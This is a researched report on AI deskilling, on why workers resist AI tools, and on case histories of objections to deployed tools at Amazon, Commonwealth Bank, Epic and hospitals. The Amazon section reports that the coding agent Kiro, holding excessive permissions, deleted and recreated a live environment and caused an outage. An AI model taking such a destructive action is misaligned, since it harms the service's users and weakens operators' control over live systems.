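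The inexperienced group was still learning. On average, they did their last-phase examinations almost two years after joining the study, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in that phase. The passage of time also makes it harder to interpret a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection did not decline after a tool was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that skills can change over three years for many other reasons.

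### People who learn with AI

Doctors who train with a detection tool might never learn to search for themselves, or they might learn from the tool what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI to three trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each doctor did after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flatter and easier to miss.

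Orzeszko and colleagues think that the tool's frequent alerts taught trainees to inspect the bowel in more detail. The AI-trained doctors seemed to spend about a minute longer on the inspection, although the time was missing for 38% of examinations. But the study had only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training, and having 6,000 patients does not compensate for that. Even the strongest possible ranking, with the three AI-trained doctors in the top three places, would occur by chance one time in 20 if the training made no difference.

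A randomised experiment on programmers found the opposite. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 people two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Most had been programming for at least four years. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

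The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI encountering more errors, typically three compared with one, and learning by fixing them. Programmers also need debugging skills to review AI-written code.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to find or check their errors, took 31 minutes and had the lowest score, 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody's job depended on learning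 Trio. It shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much, but it doesn't show how good they would be after a year.

In a review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) found that other experiments had conflicting results on whether AI help damages learning. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an assistant and found that it raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Liu and others found a loss of about 0.42 in trials with 1,222 people. In both studies, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions.

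Bastani and others compared two versions of an AI tool in a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%, compared with having no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. So when an experienced worker objects that juniors will learn nothing from an AI tool, the objection may be correct for the way the employer has set up the tool but not for AI assistance in general.

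### Pilots and the parts of a skill

Airline pilots relied on automation long before doctors and programmers had AI tools. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, their instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among pilots who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the mental work of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

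In a larger study, *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) got a different result for manual control. After having 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, they concluded that automation does erode fine motor skills. Neither study tested the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so neither can show how much skill any of them had lost. But the first study gives a reason not to judge a whole skill by its most visible part, because a supervisor who watched its pilots handle the controls would have had no reason to worry about their navigation.

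### Lost, never acquired or no longer needed

People use "deskilling" for situations that call for different responses. If the Polish result is real, those doctors lost a skill they once had, and practice might bring it back. The programmers who let AI write all their code never acquired the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls this the more awkward problem for employers. It is also harder to detect, because a new recruit has no earlier skilled performance to compare with, so a before-and-after measurement would show no decline.

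Some skills are no longer needed. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can correct a syntax error by searching the web or asking an AI model, and they expect that remembering syntax will matter less. A programmer who warns that colleagues will forget syntax may be correct, but the employer has little reason to care, though the programmer may have a strong reason if knowing it has earned them pay or respect.

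### When assisted performance is enough

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that a fall in unaided performance is not necessarily harmful. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and attend to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilots. On this view, a hospital should care about how well doctors and the tool find adenomas together.

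This is a strong reply for ordinary cases. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight points. Suppose that using the tool also lowers doctors' detection rate by six points whenever it is off, as in Poland. Patients would still be better off on average unless the tool was off for more than 57% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors in such trials may have already declined, which would make the tool look better than it is. If they had lost six points, the tool's true gain would be only two, but patients would still be better off on average unless it was off for more than a quarter of examinations, and few hospitals have outages that long.

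The average matters less when the work can't wait until the tool is working again, as when a pilot has to land a plane. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, and frequent practice on a realistic simulator for people who might have to take over other processes quickly.

Unusual cases are more of a problem than outages because the tool stays on and gives no warning. Pedersen and colleagues note that patients with inflammatory bowel disease, who made up 13% of the trial, may have abnormal tissue that the tool had not learned to recognise. A doctor who waits for the tool to mark something could miss such tissue without knowing that unaided skill was needed.

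Performance with the tool is least adequate as a standard when the worker's job is to check the tool. Scores on ordinary cases can stay high while the worker loses the ability to check it, because that ability matters only when the tool is wrong, so employers have to test it separately. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI and scheduling regular work or simulation with the tool off. Bainbridge made a similar proposal in 1983 for a short period of manual control in every shift.

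Unaided practice may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without the tool, and their unaided detection still fell. But unaided work lets an employer see a decline if someone measured performance before the tool arrived. Employers also need a record of early objections. If experienced staff described a fault when the tool was new and their successors never mention it, the engineers may have fixed it, or the successors may not know what to look for. The employer should check the original objection before treating it as out of date.

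## Surveys and field experiments on workers' motives

A doctor who warns that an AI tool will erode colleagues' skills may be thinking of patients, professional standing, or both. Several large surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked workers why they hold back from AI. Some economists have instead run experiments that changed one incentive, such as pay or what a supervisor can see, and observed whether workers' reluctance changed. The experiments are more informative because people don't always know or admit their own motives.

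### What reluctant workers say

*47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026), an article on a trade news site, reports on a survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries by Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to executives. Gartner found that 47% of those whose employers expected them to use AI were actively resisting it, mainly because they feared losing their jobs. The share among all workers surveyed would be lower, since many employers don't expect their staff to use AI. In a Gartner survey of 574 Australians in early 2026, 38% were expected to use it (Gartner, 2026). If that share held in all 40 countries, the resisters would make up about 18% of the workers surveyed.

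Blake does not give Gartner's survey question or its definition of resistance, and mentions both "quiet non-adoption" and informal workarounds. If Gartner counted both, the 47% would include both someone who never opens a chatbot and someone who falsifies records to get round a scheduling system. An employer therefore cannot usefully compare that figure with anything it measures in its own offices.

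By contrast, an earlier release from the same company (Gartner, 2025) reported that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. It argued that executives were wrong to blame the workforce when AI added little value, and that the executives' own hurry was often the cause. In Gartner's July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, 37% did not use AI available to them because their co-workers weren't using it. The two releases don't necessarily conflict, since people can be excited about AI and still resist the particular tool their employer bought.

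The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the national population, which makes its figures more trustworthy than those of a poll open to anyone. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons employees gave for rarely or never using AI when their organisation had made it available.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
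|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% |

Many people gave more than one reason, and non-users cited habit only slightly more often than privacy and ethics. Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year as a user, so its non-users rarely or never use it. Some of them have jobs in which there is little to use it for, so an employee who says AI can't assist with their work may be describing the job rather than resisting the tool. Frequent use was more common among leaders (67%) than among staff with no managerial role (46%), which Kemp attributes partly to leaders doing more writing, planning and analysis.

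The answer "prefer to keep working the way they do now" is also hard to interpret. A lawyer named Bloch told Fortune (2026) that AI was prone to inventing information when she tried it for legal research, even when the tool was built for legal work. A lawyer who returned to the old way of searching after such an experience could truthfully tick either that answer or "don't believe AI can assist". The law firm would not learn from either answer that its research tool makes up cases. The 43% with concerns about privacy and security must likewise include some people who have seen confidential data leak and others who have only read about it.

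Kemp treats all these answers as barriers to adoption, and ends by urging employers to move staff from "hesitation to consistent use". Kemp also says that a manager's support plays a critical role in decisions to use AI. Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports AI, 78% used it frequently, compared with 44% of the rest. But managers may be more supportive where the tools are more useful, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations.

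### When a worker fears for their job

Semafor's *Why your employees aren’t using AI* notes that Gallup's respondents also mentioned fears of being replaced. It is fair to give somewhat less weight to a complaint about a tool when the worker admits to such a fear, but not to dismiss it, because the fear is about what the employer will do rather than how the tool performs. A worker can consistently believe that a tool makes dangerous mistakes and that management will replace people with it anyway.

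In the earlier example, a specific, checkable objection raised the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 57%. Suppose frightened workers make such objections to sound tools 6% of the time instead of 3%, and object to faulty tools as often as before. An objection would still raise the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 40%. It would be evidence that the tool is sound only if frightened workers objected more often to sound tools than to faulty ones.

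Workers who fear for their jobs could make vague complaints about a tool's faults, since a tool that works well threatens more jobs than one that doesn't. It is much less plausible that they would invent a fault an engineer can check, because the check would soon disprove it.

### Soccer-ball factories in Pakistan

The clearest case of self-interested reluctance comes from a field experiment with a metal cutting tool. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) studied factories in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. Workers called cutters stamp the panels out of sheets of artificial leather, placing a metal die by hand and then bringing down a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutting them wastes only about 8% of a sheet.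 Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20% to 24% with the usual die.

The researchers designed a die that offsets the pentagons so that they pack more tightly, which raised the yield from about 250 pentagons per sheet to at least 272. The material saved was worth about 1% of the median firm's total costs, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. A die cost about $100, and the median firm could recover all its switching costs, including the die, within 43 days.

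In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, $300 in cash to another 18, and nothing to 79. They expected to study how the die spread from the first group to the others. But after 15 months, only five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When asked why, the other firms in that group most often cited resistance from employees.

More than 90% of the firms paid their cutters by the piece. The new die needed more careful placement, so it slowed cutters down, at least while they learned, and they gained nothing from the leather it saved. The researchers estimated, deliberately pessimistically, that pentagons would take twice as long to cut. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so cutting the pieces for a ball would take a third longer, and a cutter on an unchanged piece rate would earn 25% less per hour. The die proved only slightly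 slower in the long run, but cutters could not know this in advance.

Atkin and colleagues found evidence that cutters misinformed owners about the die's value. A cutter could truthfully have said that the die was slower, but it was still worth having for nearly every firm. It didn't threaten cutters' jobs, because slower cutting would, if anything, increase the demand for cutters. One large firm, which paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, bought 40 dies after receiving none for free.

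To test whether pay was the obstacle, the researchers ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded 16 of them of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 the same reminder, explained to the owner how piece rates gave cutters a reason to resist the die, and offered one-off bonuses of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, who also had to adjust to the new panels. Each bonus equaled about a month's earnings. To receive it, the worker had to show the owner that they could use the die competently.

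| Firms that had not yet adopted the die | Reminder only | Reminder, explanation and bonus offer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the bonus offer | – | 8 |
| Adopted within six months | 0 | 5 |

One more firm, from the reminder-only group, adopted the die in the following six months. The numbers are small, but if the offer had made no difference, the chance that all five early adopters would be in the bonus group was only about 1 in 50. The two bonuses together cost less than the median firm would save in one month.

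The firms could have solved the problem themselves. Cutters' wages are such a small part of a ball's cost that fully compensating them for a doubling of cutting time would have used less than a sixth of the savings on material. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either had not thought of this or believed that changing the pay scheme was not worth the trouble.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the money. Owners in the bonus group also heard an explanation of their workers' motives, and those who accepted the offer could watch one of their own cutters use the die. The researchers argue that the second experiment did not work merely by drawing owners' attention to the die. But a demonstration is better evidence than a cutter's word, and it may have mattered as much as the bonus. An owner could also have counted the pentagons from two sheets at any time during the first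 15 months.

Like the laboratory studies of algorithm aversion, this experiment began with a tool the researchers knew was good. It shows that workers sometimes mislead employers about such a tool to protect their pay, but not how often. None of the cutters' reported complaints concerned safety.

### Being seen to rely on AI

Workers may also avoid a tool because of how using it makes them look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if theirs was different. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that an HR specialist would score them, and that 30% would be invited back at double the pay.

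For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI help.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
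|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when they disagreed with the AI | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose switching was visible did not make up for switching less by choosing more carefully when to switch. When Almog simulated randomly cancelling 14% of the other group's switches, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's level. Visibility therefore led people to reject advice regardless of its quality, so these rejections contain no information about the tool.

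Half of the workers whose switching was visible also read that the specialist had already been told they had a strong record. This made no difference, and some workers said it raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. Their fear of a penalty was reasonable. When Almog later asked 93 of the workers to score other people's results, with pay that depended on picking the most accurate, they marked someone down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

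This is the motive in Weitzner's model, in which workers override an algorithm to look skilled, but it explains only part of the problem. Workers who always took the AI's answer would have been right about 85% of the time. Their actual accuracy was about six percentage points lower when nobody could see them switch, and visibility lowered it by less than three more points. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. People might be just as unwilling to be seen changing their answers to match a colleague's, in which case their reluctance isn't algorithm aversion.

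Help that workers didn't ask for may make them more reluctant. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. Unrequested help made people feel less competent and independent than help they had asked for, and this made them less willing to accept it. A second study of 571 people found no significant difference between an AI that waited for permission and one that went ahead. Because participants were reacting to imagined scenes, the studies show a plausible reason for resenting a pop-up assistant but don't measure how much work people would refuse to do with one.

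In some workplaces, seeing others use an AI tool seems to encourage people to try it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 as the company introduced AI agents that write and run code. An engineer's odds of trying one of these agents, Copilot CLI, were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it as if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. Engineers in the same group also do similar work, so the tool may have suited some groups better. But together with the 37% in Gartner's survey who abstained because their colleagues did, the result suggests that some non-users have no objection to the tool.

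Workers' motives for dropping a tool are also ambiguous. Microsoft engineers who already used an AI assistant in their code editor were more likely than others to try Copilot CLI but slightly less likely to keep using it. The assistant they already had may have worked well enough for them.

### Whether workers can judge a tool's value

A worker with no reason to mislead anyone can still be wrong about whether a tool helps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the code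 editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so they must often have used it when working without it would have been faster.

Outside experts were even further off. Economists and machine-learning researchers both predicted time savings of nearly 40%. A programmer on one of these projects who refused to use AI in the spring of 2025 because it slowed the work down would probably have been right, though almost everyone would have thought the programmer was being stubborn.

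People can also underrate a tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial in which freelance programmers wrote a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster but thought it had made them only about 35% more productive. Their task was small and self-contained, whereas METR's programmers were changing code they already knew well, in projects averaging more than a million lines.

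METR's earlier finding of a slowdown is now out of date. It began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% among the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Within a year, this reluctance had become the main obstacle to measuring AI's benefit. Some programmers declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

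Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted the new agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four months they studied. The number of changes does not measure their value, but a gain of that size would be unlikely if the tools slowed people down. A programmer who still refuses AI because of the 2025 trial is relying on a result that newer tools have made outdated.

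Workers' estimates of their own gains still need checking. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

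Another METR study used an AI model to estimate how long seven staff members' tasks would have taken without AI. The estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) likewise found, across 45 papers and reports on AI coding tools, that results based on developers' perceptions were more positive than objective measurements.

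A worker can't tell whether AI has saved time without knowing how long the same task would have taken without it, and they almost never find that out. This weakens claims that a tool is slow as much as claims that it is fast. But a lawyer who looks up a case cited by the tool and finds that it doesn't exist needs no such comparison. Employers should therefore measure how long the work takes when staff disagree about whether a tool saves time, but should still take reports of specific errors seriously.

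### Which incentive to remove first

Knowing a worker's motive mainly helps a manager see what would make the worker's objections more informative. If cutters lose pay by using a new die, the manager can guarantee their earnings while they learn and then ask what they think of the die. If staff worry about seeming dependent on AI, the manager can judge them on results and keep the record of who accepted which recommendation away from whoever decides on promotions. Engineers would still need that record to find faults, so the company would have to keep that use separate from promotion decisions.

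Suppose that, in the earlier example, removing such an incentive reduces vague complaints about sound tools from 30% to 10%, and complaints about faulty ones from 60% to 45%. The manager will hear fewer complaints, but each one should raise the manager's estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 33%, instead of to 18%.

Fear of losing a job is harder to remove, because workers know that an employer can promise security without intending to keep the promise. A written commitment not to cut jobs based on a trial's results would be more convincing, though an employer that plans such cuts can't honestly offer one.

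A payment can also create a new bias. Atkin and colleagues could safely reward workers for mastering the die because they already knew that it saved material. If an employer is unsure about a tool and pays staff only if the company adopts it, they have a reason to keep quiet about its faults. Usage targets can lead staff to pretend they use it. Paying staff for the time they spend on a trial, whatever the result, is safer.

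Changing a pay scheme takes time, and some objections can't wait. If a nurse reports that a tool is recommending the wrong dose, the hospital should check the dose that day, even if the nurse has strong reasons to want the tool gone.

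## Case histories of objections to deployed tools

Most employers have to judge a single objection to a single tool, without an experiment on why their staff object. People on both sides of these disputes like to cite famous cases in which workers were right or wrong, but such cases are harder to use as evidence than they look. In the best-known recent case, at Amazon, most engineers had complained about different failures from the ones that made the news.

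### Amazon's coding tool

Kiro is an AI coding agent that can make changes to software and live systems as well as suggest them. Amazon released it in July 2025. In November the company made it the recommended tool for its own engineers and said it did not plan to support any more tools from outside firms, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did.

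People Matters' *Amazon employees spend more time fixing AI-generated work* retells Guardian interviews in which several employees described problems with the company's AI tools. A developer called Dina said that Kiro often produced made-up code, which engineers had to find and fix by hand. Lisa, a supply chain engineer with more than ten years at Amazon, estimated that the tools worked about one time in three. Denny, a software engineer, said a colleague had reported saving nearly a week on a new feature by using an agent. According to Denny, other engineers then left dozens of comments on errors in the code, and the feature took at least as long as it would have without the agent.

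Denny's story shows how a company can overlook extra work that its staff see every day. The colleague probably did save a week of writing, but this made more work for the reviewers, and a dashboard that counts how often people use AI would show only a success. Anyone at Amazon could check the review comments. Lisa's one-in-three figure is weaker evidence, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the vast majority of teams reported significant value from their tools, which may also be true but does not address the complaint about who does the extra work.

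Many of the critics wanted more AI, or at least better AI, so their reluctance did not come from fear of it. About 1,500 employees backed a call for Amazon to adopt Claude Code, a rival agent made by Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Other staff did object to AI more broadly. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reported that more than 1,000 had signed a letter warning that the company's AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. Those concerns would remain even if Kiro wrote better code.

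In December 2025 one of Amazon's cloud services failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had let the AI coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, a senior employee of the cloud division told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages in which engineers let the AI resolve an issue without human intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable."

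Amazon blamed user error, saying that a misconfigured role had given the engineer wider access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The failure affected one service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the report of a second outage entirely false. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

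The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The agent needed the excessive permissions to delete the environment, but it also chose deletion over a smaller repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, though a person might have hesitated. The company responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which guards against both kinds of mistake.

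It is less clear that anyone warned Amazon. None of the published accounts includes a warning from before December that an agent with too much access might delete something, and calling the event foreseeable afterward does not show that anyone predicted it. The engineers' known complaints, about wrong code and wasted time, gave Amazon some reason to supervise Kiro closely but did not identify the fault in its permissions.

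In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that an outage on 2 March lost Amazon 120,000 orders and one on 5 March lost a further 6.3 million. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a trend of incidents involving AI-assisted changes. The contributing factors it listed included new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established," as quoted by Futurism. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and that the later one omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes.

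Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page of the company's internal wiki. Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI goes too far, because an engineer who read the page directly might have noticed how old it was, though they might also have made the same mistake. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone deleted the line to hide an embarrassing fact or to correct an error in the draft.

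Amazon can have outages without coding agents. In October 2025 a bug in its automation software took down parts of the cloud business for 15 hours, a much more serious failure than the one in December. To find out whether AI-assisted changes are riskier, someone would have to compare their incident rate with that of other changes. Amazon has the records to do this but has not published such a comparison.

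Amazon's response did not depend on the cause. For 90 days the company imposed what an executive called "controlled friction" on about 335 systems that customers rely on directly, such as ordering and payments. Engineers needed extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks before making critical changes. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this. When the cause is disputed, extra checks on the most dangerous changes are a reasonable precaution, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

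Staff later got some of what they had asked for. *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* (Tangermann) reports that Amazon opened Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to its engineers about six months after the November memo. The company said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, but that is weak evidence that they prefer it, because there was a usage target and some staff inflated their figures. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had also revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. These changes suggest that the complaints had some merit, though Amazon also had commercial reasons to let its engineers use the best tools on the market.

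### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Staff at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a claim that the bank could check against its own records. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

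Union members called this "an outright lie". They said that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*. The union said the bank would not disclose its call figures, so it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and that the roles were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). It apologised to the staff and let them choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

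The staff who objected stood to lose their jobs, but the bank could check their claims against its call logs and overtime records, so they had little information that the bank lacked. The staff had noticed something that the people planning the cuts had either not looked at or not taken seriously.

The bank's own figure should also have raised doubts. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 workers, or nine a day. Even if the fall was real, it could justify 45 redundancies only if a typical call kept someone busy for about 50 minutes.

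The voice bot may still have worked as the bank said. Suppose that staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, that the bot now handles 2,000 of them, and that customers start making 3,000 more. Staff then take 51,000 calls and need more colleagues, even though the bot works. The bank did not publish the figures needed to tell whether something like this happened. The union won an argument about staffing, and the case is poor evidence that voice bots fail.

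The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. The reversal alone would not show this, because a company can settle a dispute without having been wrong, and bad publicity and the tribunal case may have hastened the reversal. The bank also dropped plans to cut 11 other roles, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*, but a dispute over technology jobs continued.

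### The Epic sepsis model

Some tools fail without any well-known objection from the people using them. Epic Systems, which provides electronic health records to many US hospitals, also supplied them with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model can alert staff when the risk is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

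Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 67% of them. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts would have been false. The model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

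There seems to be no documented protest by clinicians before this study. Wong and colleagues tested a model that hundreds of hospitals had adopted with little independent evidence, and they did not present their work as a response to complaints. Michigan's hospital did switch the alerts off in April 2020 because too many were false, but this was after the period the study covered, and the pandemic had changed the mix of patients.

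Doctors and nurses were badly placed to notice the model's main fault, which was that it missed cases of sepsis. They could see false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert, and someone treating a septic patient has no particular reason to look up the score afterward. A single nurse also sees too few cases to estimate what share the model misses. The lack of protest was therefore weak evidence that the model worked, even if everyone felt free to speak.

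Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on. In 2022 it released a reworked version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original version using only predictions made before clinicians began to suspect sepsis, and found them about as good as guessing. Part of the model's apparent skill had come from data on the tests and treatments doctors ordered when they already suspected sepsis.

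Even an inaccurate model can be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial in one American emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed doctors and pharmacists the Epic sepsis model's warnings for only some patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. A nurse who objects to the alerts today because of the 2021 study may be right, but the hospital would have to test its own version with its own staff to find out.

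### Computerised drug ordering

Doctors have also objected to much simpler software. In late 2002, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles began requiring doctors to enter drug and test orders on a computer instead of writing them down. The doctors complained that entering orders took far too long and that the system put patients at risk. After about three months, several hundred of them demanded that the hospital withdraw it, and in January 2003 the hospital did.

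The doctors at Cedars-Sinai knew at first hand how much time the computerised ordering system took. Their complaint also concerned their own convenience, but that is hard to separate from patient care, because a doctor who spends longer at a computer has less time for patients. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how patients fared with and without the system, so the doctors' claim about safety remains untested. Roughly a decade later, the hospital reintroduced computerised ordering with different software and kept it.

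Better evidence came from two children's hospitals that bought their ordering systems from the same vendor. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh from elsewhere. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) then looked for the same increase in mortality in the intensive care unit at Seattle's children's hospital.

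| Patients | Died before the system arrived | Died afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle, children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |

The rise in Pittsburgh was statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the children were. The small fall in Seattle could easily have been due to chance.

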